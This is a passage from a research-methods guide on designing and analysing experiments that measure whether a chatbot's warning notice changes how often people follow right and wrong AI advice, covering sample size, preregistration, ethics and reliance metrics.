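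The drawback is that people adjust to errors they notice. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults an AI tool's ten attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which earned them 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

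Someone who has caught the chatbot making several mistakes in ten questions may distrust the next wrong answer whether or not she sees a notice, so the notice would have little effect. Her experience could also make the notice more believable. A high error rate might matter less here than in Anthis and colleagues' study, because their participants could plainly see which diagrams had failed, whereas a wrong answer about tenancy law may go unnoticed. A company that can run longer sessions could lower the error rate to a quarter by giving each person fifteen right answers and five wrong ones.

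### Whether participants answer first

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice and then answered again. Some measures of reliance require comparing the two answers to see whether the advice changed a participant's mind. Bo and colleagues used this procedure partly to discourage copying. Crowdworkers have no stake in the questions and may copy advice that appears at once, which would make overreliance look more common than it is among people who care about the answer.

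But making people answer first is itself a cognitive forcing function. Buçinca and colleagues tested it alongside two others, a 30-second wait and a button that revealed the AI's suggestion on request.

*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) tested whether people do better with ChatGPT's help if they can first try to answer alone. The experiment gave 130 people the Monty Hall problem and the bat-and-ball problem, two puzzles that tempt most people into a quick wrong answer. People without help averaged 33.0%, those who could open ChatGPT's prepared answers immediately averaged 48.8%, and those who could first answer alone averaged 66.7%. The last group also opened twice as many of ChatGPT's answers as the second (52 against 26). The two ChatGPT groups were small, with 39 and 41 people. ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so the experiment shows that trying first made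 people use good advice more, but not whether they would have resisted bad advice. Participants could skip the first answer and did so only once, but real users might skip it more often.

Even so, the 18-point difference is larger than any effect the company can reasonably expect from its notice. If everyone in the study had to answer first, the control arm would already contain a forcing function, and the company would learn only what the notice adds to it. People who have just worked out their own answer may check conflicting advice without a reminder, so a useful notice could appear to have no effect.

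Most people ask a general chatbot because they don't have an answer yet, so the company should use one-stage answering, with the advice available from the start. The group without a chatbot can show how well people do alone. For a homework tutor that pupils consult after attempting a problem, two-stage answering would be more realistic. A team that can't decide can assign half its participants to each procedure, as ChatBench did, and see whether the intervention's effect differs between the two.

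### Incentives and feedback

People are more likely to check an answer when a mistake would have consequences for them. Bo and colleagues paid participants $1.28 plus an accuracy bonus of up to 26 cents, of which they earned 7 cents on average. These participants had much less reason to check answers than someone who could lose a deposit.

The company can work out what bonus would make checking worthwhile. At $10 an hour, a minute of checking costs a participant about 17 cents of her time. If half the answers are wrong, a check that always finds the truth earns her, on average, only half the bonus more than accepting the answer would. Checking is therefore not worth her time if the bonus is below about 34 cents per question, so the company might pay 40 cents.

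The experiment should not tell participants how they did until the end. Chatbot users seldom find out right away that an answer was wrong. If participants did, they would all soon become wary, and the arms would look more alike. Anthis and colleagues withheld results to keep participants from learning from them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) shows people whether each decision was correct and then asks how much they trust the AI, because it tracks how trust changes.

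### Who takes part

Almost all of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recruited lay people or crowdworkers, with an average of about 309 participants. Members of the public are the right people to test a general chatbot, but relying on them is a weakness in a study of software for radiologists.

Crowdworkers still differ from the general public. Bo and colleagues accepted only those who had completed at least 50 tasks with a success rate of 98% or more. People with such a record probably read instructions more carefully than someone using a chatbot on a phone at a bus stop. Anthis and colleagues used quotas to match their sample to the US adult population in age, gender and race, but these quotas don't correct for how carefully people read. The company could also invite some of its own users and check whether the notice has a similar effect on them.

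Some participants may secretly have an AI do the study for them. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a Prolific study in which 45% of participants behaved in ways that suggested, but didn't prove, AI use. The study had few protections against bots. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues had nine AI agents each complete a survey 40 times. Every agent failed at least one of the checks meant to expose it, but no check reliably caught them all, and a commercial traffic filter caught none. Written answers were the best way to tell the agents from people. The cheapest agents cost only the electricity to run them. The estimated share of survey takers that are agents is still low on most platforms, but the researchers warn that low costs could change this.

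Secret AI use is a particular problem in this experiment because a participant who pastes the question into a second chatbot will reject the wrong answers and appear to have heeded the notice. Some real users check answers this way, and the notice may lead more participants to do it, so the company can't simply exclude everyone who does. It can screen out fully automated participants before assigning anyone to an arm, using several checks and a short written answer. At the end, it can ask everyone what other tools they used and promise, as Rilla and colleagues did, that the answer will not affect their pay.

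### How many people

The sample size depends on how often people follow wrong answers without the notice and on the smallest change that the company wants to detect. It also depends on two risks, finding an effect where there is none and missing a real one. Suppose that people follow 60% of wrong answers without the notice and the company wants to detect a fall to 50%. By convention it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction (a *two-sided* test) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% *power*). These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. If each person answers one question with wrong advice, the number needed in each arm is:

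n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385

The middle bracket is the sum of the variances of a yes-or-no outcome in the two arms. The difference at the end is squared, so detecting a fall of 5 points instead of 10 takes about four times as many people, roughly 1,530. The company should take the possibility of a smaller fall seriously, because general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in Blanchard and colleagues' review.

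Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but five answers from one person carry less information than five answers from five people, because some people accept nearly everything. If a person's answers correlate at 0.2, the company needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many answers as it would if each came from a different person. That is 693 answers per arm, from about 140 people. Each further question helps less, and even with unlimited questions the company would need 77 people per arm.

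Bo and colleagues planned for about 200 answers per condition on each task and got them by asking 100 people two questions each. If the two answers from each person had a correlation of 0.2, those answers would provide as much information as about 167 independent ones.

When the AI's advice is right, the company has to show that the intervention doesn't make people follow it much less often. A statistically insignificant difference doesn't show this, since a small study can miss a large drop. With two of Bo and colleagues' interventions, people followed right advice less often on the reasoning questions, though not significantly. By rough arithmetic, each arm had about 100 answers with right advice, and the participant had started out wrong, and so could gain by switching, in only about 64 of them. With so few answers, the margin of error on a difference between arms is around 15 points either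 way, so the study could have missed a substantial drop.

A *non-inferiority test* takes a loss of 5 points or more as the starting assumption, and the notice passes only if the data rule out a loss that large. Because only a loss matters, the company puts the whole 5% risk on one side, which changes 1.96 to 1.645. If people in both arms really follow 80% of right answers, the number per arm is:

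n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 790

| What the company wants to show | People per arm, one answer each | People per arm, five answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Following of wrong answers falls from 60% to 50% | 385 | 140 |
| Following of right answers falls by less than 5 points, if the notice truly costs nothing | 790 | 285 |
| The same, if the notice truly costs 2 points | 2,280 | 820 |

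Showing that the notice is harmless takes about twice as many people as showing that it works, mainly because the company wants to rule out a loss half the size of the benefit it hopes to find. The last row is more worrying because, if the notice really causes a 2-point loss, which the company would accept, a study of 285 people per arm will probably fail to prove that the loss is below 5 points.

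The company chooses 285 people per arm, each seeing five right and five wrong answers. That gives it a 98% chance of detecting the 10-point fall and, if the notice has no harmful effect, nearly an 80% chance of passing both tests. With fifteen right answers per person, about 200 people per arm would be enough. To allow for dropouts, the company recruits 320 people for each of the three arms, and another 100 to work without the chatbot. Paying 1,060 people $10 an hour for half an hour costs $5,300, plus bonuses and the platform's fees.

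The analysis must also account for each participant answering more than once. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) used a mixed-effects logistic regression, a model of yes-or-no outcomes that gives each participant a separate baseline. The company should add a baseline for each question too, since some wrong answers mislead nearly everyone. It should then convert the result from odds into percentage points to compare the loss with its 5-point limit.

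### What to write down before seeing the data

*Preregistration* means filing the hypotheses, outcomes, exclusions and analysis in a dated record before collecting data. Both Bo and colleagues and Anthis and colleagues did this. One of Anthis and colleagues' tests shows why it matters. They had predicted that a single error on an easy task would lower bids at least as much as three errors on hard tasks, give or take 5 cents. The bids differed by 2 cents, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a 5-cent gap (p = 0.050), so they reported that the prediction had failed. If they could have set the margin after seeing the data, 6 cents would have seemed just as reasonable, and the prediction would have passed.

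The plan should also include the company's method for handling multiple comparisons. Hussein Keke and colleagues compared three groups in pairs after an overall test had shown that the groups differed. They reported p = 0.029 for the 18-point difference between answering first and getting help immediately. That difference would not have been significant under the stricter Holm–Bonferroni correction used by Buçinca and colleagues, which compares the smallest of three p-values with 0.017 and the next with 0.025. Either method is defensible for three groups, but a researcher who chooses between them after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the preferred result.

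The company does not need to correct for multiple comparisons in its two main tests, because the notice must pass both. It would need to if it tested four wordings against the control and released whichever did best. Without a correction, the risk of at least one false alarm could then rise from 5% to about 19%.

A *manipulation check* tests whether participants received the intervention. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to identify the features highlighted in the AI's explanation before they could continue, to make sure they read it. Such a check would ruin a test of a notice, because it would force people to read something that many users skip. The company should ask only at the end which line, if any, appeared beneath the answers. It should keep people who didn't see the notice in the main analysis, since being overlooked is one way a notice fails.

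Exclusions and dropouts can undo the random assignment. Buçinca and colleagues removed 49 of 260 participants for repeatedly picking ingredients that weren't in the picture of a meal. Removing careless answers is sensible, but this rule would have hidden it if one design had made more people careless. Hussein Keke and colleagues removed 17 people for inconsistencies such as reporting that they had used ChatGPT when they had opened none of its answers. This rule presumably removed people mostly from the groups that had ChatGPT, which ended up with 39 and 41 people, against 50 in the group without it. The company should exclude people only for what they did before assignment wherever it can, report how many left each arm, and check whether the conclusion still holds if everyone who left the notice arm is assumed to have followed the wrong answers.

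The company should also name in advance any groups that it will examine separately. Buçinca and colleagues checked whether their interventions helped more when people enjoyed effortful thinking, and found that on average they did. The company might compare people who use chatbots daily with people who rarely do. If the notice's effect differed between two equal-sized groups by as much as its overall effect, the company would need four times as many people to detect that difference, about 560 per arm instead of 140. With 285 per arm, it should treat a subgroup result as a reason for another study.

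Finally, the company writes down what it will do with each possible result. It will release the notice if the 95% confidence interval for the fall in following wrong answers is entirely above zero and the one-sided 95% upper limit on the fall in following right answers is below 5 points. For example, the notice might reduce the following of wrong answers from 60% to 51%, with an interval for the fall of about 4 to 14 points, and the following of right answers from 80% to 78%. The notice meets the first condition, but the upper limit on the fall in following right answers is 5.4 points, so it fails the second and the company does not release it. If that fall had been 1 point, the limit would have been 4.3 and the notice would have passed.

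Without a written rule, someone would surely argue that the notice should pass because 2 points is less than 5. Failing the test doesn't prove that the notice is harmful, and the rule can allow for a larger study or revised wording. The company must not keep adding participants until the notice passes, unless it planned for this and tightened the test accordingly. If the notice passes, the company should also set a date to review it again, because people may stop reading it after some weeks.

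### Ethics

The experiment deliberately gives people wrong answers, and some participants will believe them. The company should choose questions where believing a wrong answer for an hour would do little harm, which excludes questions about drug doses or what to do about chest pain. Before participants leave, the company should show them which answers were wrong, along with the correct answers and their sources. People who quit halfway will miss this *debriefing*, so the company should send them the corrections through the recruitment platform.

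Telling participants in the consent form that some of the chatbot's answers are false would warn every arm, so the control arm would no longer resemble the product. Withholding this is a mild deception, as is presenting text the researchers wrote as the chatbot's own. A reasonable compromise is to tell participants beforehand that the study is about how they use a chatbot's answers and that some details must wait until the end, then explain everything and let them withdraw their data. An ethics board should approve the plan first. Anthis and colleagues obtained this approval and informed consent, and debriefed participants afterwards.

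If the company excludes vulnerable people to protect them, such as those who read poorly or are in debt, it may release a notice that doesn't work for the users who most need it. It can include them safely by using invented cases instead of their own problems and by making it easy to stop without losing pay. Children and people in crisis need further protections, including specialist supervision and a rule for ending the study early.

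Consent is weaker in an A/B test. The company can run one without telling users they are in a study, and terms of service that few people read are a poor substitute for asking. The risk is small for a one-line notice, and companies change such text all the time without randomizing anything. But planting false answers in a live chatbot would be indefensible, because users would act on the answers and the company couldn't reliably reach those users with a correction. A live experiment should use only mistakes the model makes anyway, and someone outside the product team should be able to stop it. Once a trial has shown that the notice prevents serious errors, the company no longer has a good reason to withhold it from half its users.

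## Measuring reliance from behaviour

The company testing its notice chose to measure how often people follow wrong answers and how often they follow right ones. Other researchers condense the same behaviour into a single number, using one of at least half a dozen measures. A warning can look helpful by one measure and harmful by another, even when the data are the same.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

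The simplest measure is the *agreement fraction*:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all final answers

A researcher can calculate how often participants' answers match the AI's even if participants never answered without the AI. But this measure counts every match as reliance, including matches that would have happened anyway. A New York shop owner who already knows that she must take cash will agree with a chatbot that says so, without having relied on it.

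Two-stage answering, with one answer before the advice and one after, lets researchers remove these coincidences. They look only at cases in which the first answer differed from the advice, and calculate the *switch fraction*:

switch fraction = first answers changed to the AI's ÷ first answers that differed from the AI's

Neither fraction measures whether the AI was right. People who switch every time have a switch fraction of 100%, however bad the advice is.

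With numerical estimates, people can also rely on the AI partially. Suppose that someone guesses that a jar holds 600 beans, sees that the AI's estimate is 800 and settles on 700. She has moved halfway to the advice, so her *weight of advice* is 0.5:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

This measure also doesn't account for the quality of the advice, and it becomes erratic when the first estimate is already close to the advice. In the bean-counting task that Bo and colleagues used, one participant changed their estimate from 600 to 4,480 after the AI suggested 544, which gives a weight of −69.3. The researchers excluded weights below −5 or above 5. Averages can mislead too, because many participants either adopted the advice in full or ignored it. An average of 0.5 might mean that everyone moved halfway towards the advice, or that half the participants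 adopted it in full and the rest kept their first estimate.

To treat reliance on estimates as a yes-or-no outcome, researchers have to choose how far a participant must move towards the AI's advice to count as relying on it. Bo and colleagues tried three thresholds. Participants relied on the AI in 79.7% of trials if any movement counted, in 60.7% if they had to move more than halfway, and in 32.7% if they had to adopt the advice almost exactly. The threshold also affected the conclusions about one intervention, which withheld the AI's final figure so that participants had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. It significantly reduced reliance on bad advice at the two looser thresholds but not at the strictest.

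### Separating right advice from wrong

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that do take account of whether the advice was right. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they needed to, and *relative self-reliance* (RSR) is how often they keep a right answer when the AI contradicts it:

RAIR = switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases in which the AI was right and the first answer wrong

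RSR = right first answers kept ÷ cases in which the AI was wrong and the first answer right

Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. Only a person who can tell right advice from wrong will score high on both, so a researcher needs to report them together. Bo and colleagues also combine them into the *appropriate reliance ratio*:

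appropriate reliance ratio = RAIR ÷ (1 − RSR)

Since 1 − RSR is the rate at which people follow wrong advice, a ratio of 1 means that they follow right and wrong advice equally often. But people can have a good ratio while ignoring nearly all of the AI's advice. Someone who follows 6% of right advice and 4% of wrong advice has a ratio of 1.5, the same as someone who follows 60% and 40%.

Researchers also differ over cases where both the person and the AI are wrong. For example, a participant might first choose B on a multiple-choice question and the AI recommend D, when the right answer is A. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases. Bo and colleagues include them on their multiple-choice questions, counting a switch to D as overreliance and staying with B as correct self-reliance. They reason that switching would not have improved the participant's score, and that the participant might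 learn something by working on the question alone. On the bean-counting task, they count a move to a number closer to the correct one as good reliance.

RSR can change considerably depending on whether researchers include cases in which both the person's first answer and the AI's advice were wrong. Suppose an AI gives 100 pieces of wrong advice, all different from people's first answers. In 40 cases the first answer was right, and people keep it 16 times. In the other 60 the first answer was also wrong, and people keep it 12 times because they are less sure of it. RSR is 16 ÷ 40 = 40% without the cases in which both were wrong, and 28 ÷ 100 = 28% with them.

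Researchers calculate overreliance in more than one way. Raees and Papangelis define it as the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by all initial disagreements. Many experimenters divide only by the cases where the advice was wrong. If the AI is wrong in 30 of 100 disagreements and people follow it in 18 of those 30, overreliance is 18% by the first formula and 60% by the second. By the first formula, overreliance would fall if the AI improved, even if people's behaviour stayed the same.

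Their review shows little agreement among researchers on which measures to report. Of its 22 experiments, 16 reported the accuracy of final answers, 13 overreliance, ten RAIR and nine RSR. Eight reported underreliance, eight the agreement fraction and eight the switch fraction. The review lists only two experiments that reported both overreliance and RAIR, which makes it hard to compare results across the set. Four reported overreliance but neither underreliance nor RAIR, so their reliance measures could not show whether an intervention had also made people reject good advice.

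### One warning, several verdicts

The measures can conflict, as in this invented example. People and an AI disagree on 100 two-option questions, so one side is always right. The AI is right on 70 questions and the people are right on 30. Without a warning, people follow 80% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. A warning lowers these rates to 60% and 40%. These are the true rates, with no chance variation.

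Without the warning, people get 56 answers right by following the AI and 12 by resisting it, 68 in total. With the warning, they get 42 right by following the AI and 18 by resisting it, 60 in total.

| Measure | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (RAIR) | 80% | 60% |
| Wrong advice followed (1 − RSR) | 60% | 40% |
| Switch fraction | 74% | 54% |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.33 | 1.50 |
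| Sensitivity | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Criterion | −0.55 | 0 |
| Correct final answers, AI right in 70 | 68 | 60 |
| Correct final answers, AI right in 30 | 52 | 60 |

The people who saw the warning ended up with eight fewer correct answers, but a developer who reported only overreliance or the appropriate reliance ratio would conclude that the warning had worked.

The last two rows are based on *joint accuracy*, the share of final answers that are correct after people have seen the advice. This measure is closest to what most users want, but it doesn't show how people reached their answers. It also becomes less sensitive if researchers include questions on which the person and the AI agreed from the start. If 100 such questions were added, 90 of them answered correctly, the fall from 68% to 60% would become a fall from 79% to 75%.

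Joint accuracy also depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If it is right in only 30 of the 100 disagreements, as might happen when tenancy lawyers consult a weak chatbot about tenancy law, the same warning raises the number of correct answers from 52 to 60. People follow the same percentages of right and wrong advice as in the previous example, but there is more wrong advice to resist.

If the AI is right in exactly half the disagreements, people get 60 answers right with or without the warning. So in a study that shows right and wrong advice equally often, a warning could appear to make no difference to accuracy even if it would make users of a good chatbot less accurate. A developer should take the two rates of following from the experiment and recalculate joint accuracy for the mix of right and wrong advice that users actually meet. The result is still approximate, because people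 may follow the AI at different rates once they have seen how often it errs.

### Sensitivity and criterion

*Signal detection theory* helps to explain what the warning did. Psychologists use it to study tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen, in which observers can differ in how well they see and in how readily they report a blip. Applied to AI advice, *sensitivity* is how well people tell right advice from wrong, and the *criterion* is how much persuading they need before they follow any of it. With H for the rate of following right advice and F for the rate of following wrong advice:

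sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0.84 for 80%, 0.25 for 60%, and −0.25 for 40%. Sensitivity is therefore 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 without the warning. With the warning, it is 0.25 − (−0.25), which comes to 0.51 using unrounded values. A sensitivity of zero means that people follow right and wrong advice equally often.

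The criterion rose from −0.55 to 0, so people who had been inclined to follow the AI became neutral. The warning made them more cautious but no better at judging the advice. The appropriate reliance ratio rose only because they followed less advice overall, whether it was right or wrong, so the increase obscured the lack of improvement in their judgement.

A more cautious criterion is not necessarily better. With a sensitivity of 0.59 and an AI that is right in 70% of disagreements, people would do best to follow about 96% of the right advice and 87% of the wrong advice. They would then get about 71 out of 100 disagreements right, only one more than if they always followed the AI. People who are this bad at spotting errors should nearly always defer to a good AI, and a warning that stops them from deferring will make them get fewer answers right.

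Signal detection has its own weaknesses. The formulas assume that the strength of people's evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right advice and one for wrong. They don't give a usable score if someone follows all or none of the advice, so researchers have to adjust for these cases. The measures also need a lot of data. If the figures in the example came from a real sample of 100 disagreements per arm, the difference between 0.59 and 0.51 would be far too small to distinguish from chance. Sensitivity doesn't account for how serious each kind of mistake is.

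### Relying at the wrong rate or on the wrong questions

Without the warning, people in the example got 68 answers right, two fewer than if they had always followed the AI. This suggests they relied on it too little. But they also followed 60% of its wrong advice, which suggests they relied on it too much. Guo and colleagues point to the same contradiction in published research. They blame the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which doesn't distinguish between following the AI too often or too seldom and following it at a sensible rate but on the wrong questions.

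Their framework treats the person's own answer and the AI's answer as two recommendations and works out how well an ideally rational decision-maker could choose between them. Suppose the 100 disagreements fall into two kinds that participants can tell apart. Sixty are about city rules, where the AI is right 90% of the time, and 40 are about recent court rulings, where it is right 40% of the time. The AI is still right in 70 of the 100 cases.

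The *rational baseline* is the score from always following the AI, which is the better of the two overall, and here it is 70. The *rational benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker, who follows the AI on city rules and the person on court rulings, and gets 54 + 24 = 78 right. She follows the AI in 60% of the disagreements, and Guo and colleagues call this share the *appropriate reliance level*.

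To separate the two problems, the next step requires the ideal decision-maker to follow the AI in 74 cases, as often as people without the warning did. She can still choose which cases, so she picks those where the AI's chance of being right exceeds the person's by the most. These are all 60 questions about city rules and 14 about court rulings, and she can expect 75.2 correct answers.

The *reliance loss* is the difference between 78 and 75.2, and it comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The *discrimination loss* is the difference between 75.2 and the 68 that people actually got right, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

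| Correct answers out of 100 | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal decision-maker | 78 | 78 |
| Ideal decision-maker, following the AI as often as people did | 75.2 | 73.2 |
| People | 68 | 60 |
| Reliance loss | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Discrimination loss | 7.2 | 13.2 |

With the warning, people followed the AI in 54 cases, which is closer to the ideal 60 than the 74 without it. The reliance loss still grew, because ignoring the AI on a question about city rules loses an average of 0.8 correct answers, whereas following it on a court ruling loses only 0.2. Guo and colleagues therefore measure losses by their effect on the score, not by distance from the appropriate rate.

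Dividing both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, 8 points here, makes them comparable across experiments. Without the warning, the reliance loss is then 0.35 and the discrimination loss is 0.90. These add up to 1.25, and any total above 1 means people would have done better by always following whichever recommender was better overall.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than people at this task that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, and people did worse than the AI alone in every condition. Whatever interface it tested, the experiment was very unlikely to show people and AI together outperforming the AI alone.

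The reanalysis also compared people who saw a heatmap of the words behind the AI's verdict with people who were told the AI's accuracy. Their reliance losses were similar, but the people told the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that knowing the accuracy helped people recognise when the AI would do better than they would. That is hard to accept without further evidence, because the accuracy figure was the same for every review.

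Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school reasoning questions with an AI of roughly equal ability. People using the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explaining the AI's advice did not improve their results further. The researchers suspected that the explanations had led people to rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than they should have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. A warning that only made these people more cautious would therefore have helped them little, but an explanation that showed where the AI tends to fail might have helped.

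In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction together with the case, and others made their own prediction before seeing the AI's. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought how often they followed the AI closer to the ideal without helping them choose when to follow it.

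The framework's weak point is the benchmark, because researchers have to estimate how likely the AI is to be right in each case. If every defendant is different, the data contain only one outcome for each, and an ideal decision-maker fitted to those data in effect knows the answers beforehand. Guo and colleagues treat this decision-maker's performance as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases and check the estimates on data they set aside. Their main results use the upper limit, which probably exaggerates the discrimination losses, though they report that their conclusions also held with grouped cases.

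A large discrimination loss doesn't show whether people misjudged the AI or themselves. The framework also doesn't fit estimates, because it requires the decision-maker to choose one of the two recommendations, while people making estimates can settle on a number in between.

### When the intervention changes people's first answers

The switch fraction, RAIR and RSR all leave out questions on which the first answer matched the advice. This can bias a comparison between arms even in a randomised experiment. Participants usually finish one question before starting the next, so by the second question those in the warning arm have already read the warning. If it makes them think harder before giving their first answers, they will disagree with the AI on different questions from the control arm, and the measures will compare the two arms on different sets of questions.

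Suppose each arm answers 100 two-option questions on which the AI is wrong. In the control arm, people's first answers are right on 50, and they keep 40 of these after seeing the advice, for an RSR of 80%. In the other arm, a warning leads people to work harder, and their first answers are right on 70. They keep 40 of the 50 that the control arm also got right, but only eight of the other 20, which they are less sure of. Their RSR is 48 ÷ 70, or 69%. If everyone whose first answer matched the wrong advice sticks with it, the warning has raised the number of correct final answers from 40 to 48. A researcher who looked only at RSR would conclude that the warning had made overreliance worse.

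An intervention can also bias RSR upward. If it made people careless with their first answers, they might get only the obvious questions right, and RSR would rise because those answers are easier to defend.

The simplest remedy is to count every question. In this example, the final answer matches the wrong advice on 60% of questions in the control arm and 52% in the warning arm, so the improvement is visible. The company planned its main outcomes this way. Researchers who also want RAIR and RSR can collect all the first answers before anyone sees the intervention. Guo and colleagues illustrate their framework with such a design, in which participants judge 20 cases alone and then judge the same 20 again with the AI. This design takes longer, and people may remember their earlier answers.

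Bo and colleagues collected first answers one question at a time and dropped the 12.9% of reasoning answers that matched the advice. Each participant answered only two reasoning questions and two estimation questions, so the bias is probably small, but it could be much larger in a session with dozens of questions.

### Conversations without a single piece of advice

All these measures depend on the assumption that the AI gives one piece of advice, which a person either follows or doesn't. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this assumption fails in conversation. Someone choosing between two cities might ask a chatbot for help and get arguments for both, with a mild recommendation for one. If she accepts its argument about rents but moves to the other city, it is unclear whether she relied on the chatbot. There may also be no first answer to compare with her decision, because she formed her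 opinion during the conversation. The chatbot may also have influenced which questions she thought to ask.

Reliance on longer answers is also harder to measure because they can be partly right. A user might accept the general direction of an answer, doubt one of its facts and copy a sentence. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how many of the output's words or suggestions people adopt, and recording whether they click on sources or ask follow-up questions.

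One definition of overreliance and underreliance depends on the user's goal. A person overrelies if she relies on the model and does not achieve her goal. She underrelies if she does not rely on the model and misses a goal she would have achieved by relying on it. The definition of overreliance doesn't include a comparison with what would have happened without the model, so someone who uses a chatbot to write a job application and doesn't get the job has overrelied, even if her own letter would also have failed. An experiment can supply this comparison by giving some people the same task without the chatbot.

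In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in how people used the mouse and keyboard. They asked 77 participants, recruited through two universities, to use a chatbot for three tasks: ranking 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a 700-word science article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. They had instructed the chatbot to give a wrong ranking, alter 11 facts from the article, and include 20 false details about the trip, such as wrong admission prices. The chatbot defended these errors if participants questioned them.

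For the article and the trip, the overreliance score was the share of the planted errors that ended up in the participant's work. For the ranking, it was how much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers cut these records into segments of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar ones. Of the 154 groups, 54 passed the consistency checks, and 18 of those were associated with clearly high or low overreliance.

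In the trip-planning task, participants with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low overreliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. Reading the task carefully at the start was also a sign of low overreliance. In the ranking task, some participants with high overreliance went back to the chatbot for each item, while those with low overreliance read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves. Others with high overreliance hesitated and questioned the chatbot but eventually accepted its answer. In the article task, participants with high overreliance moved around the page in broad sweeps and pasted long passages at the end, while those with low overreliance went to particular places and edited them.

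The evidence doesn't yet show that a developer could use these patterns to spot overreliance as it happens and interrupt only the people who need it. Each segment is given the person's score for the whole task, so the researchers can't tell whether someone missed an error during the behaviour they associate with missed errors. One of their checks kept a group of segments if its scores did not differ significantly between two parts of the data, but with so few people, this check could easily miss a real difference.

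Pasting is also one way a planted error gets into someone's work, so some connection between pasting and keeping errors was almost inevitable. When a chatbot is right, pasting its paragraphs is a quick way to finish, so a developer who interrupted all heavy pasters would discourage reliance on good and bad answers alike. The scores are also flawed, because they divide the errors people kept by all the errors the researchers planted. Someone who wrote a very short itinerary would have had fewer chances to include false details, and so could look more careful than she was.

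For writing, researchers can also compare the finished text with what the AI suggested. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and complete one analytical and one creative writing task, with AI help on at least one. The researchers then measured how closely each text resembled the AI's suggestion in wording, structure, meaning and sentiment.

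A similarity score is hard to interpret on its own, because two people writing about the same story will use some of the same words anyway. Welzel and Vincent therefore scored every text against the same AI suggestion, including texts by people who had never seen it. If, for example, texts written without help shared 20% of their vocabulary with the suggestion and texts written with help shared 35%, the story and the task would account for the 20%, and the 15-point difference would be an estimate of the AI's influence.

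People who saw a complete AI answer wrote texts more similar to it in wording and sentiment. It is less clear whether a complete answer influences writers more than an outline does. The complete answer always came with the analytical task and the outline with the creative one, so the task could explain any difference in influence.

A similarity score also can't show whether the influence was bad. Welzel and Vincent had checked their suggestions for errors, and they call what they measured *adoption* to distinguish it from overreliance. A writer who borrows a good point in her own words may be using the tool well, but a measure based on wording wouldn't detect that she had used it. Welzel and Vincent also built a writing page that shows writers their similarity scores as they work. In a trial with four students, it seemed to make them more aware of what they were borrowing. But writers who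 can see the score can also lower it by swapping in synonyms, without thinking harder about the content.

A developer testing a warning in a writing tool could combine the two approaches. Researchers would list true and false details beforehand, include them in the tool's suggestions, and count how many of each appeared in the finished text. A group that wrote without suggestions would show how many of those details people include anyway. If the warning reduced only the number of false details, it would have made writers more discerning. If it reduced both numbers equally, it would only have made them use the tool less.

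## Measuring trust, confidence and satisfaction by questionnaire

A browser log can record that a user opened a source, but not whether she doubted the chatbot's answer, so the company testing its notice would have to ask her. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 measured behaviour and also collected ratings, most often of confidence, trust or mental effort. These questions are easy to add, and a developer in a hurry may be tempted to rely on them alone.

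### The standard trust scale

Researchers studying trust in AI most often use a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". In the original study, trust and distrust ratings had correlations of about −0.95, so Jian and colleagues treated them as two ends of one scale. Many researchers therefore reverse the distrust ratings, turning a 6 into a 2, and average all 12 into a single trust score.

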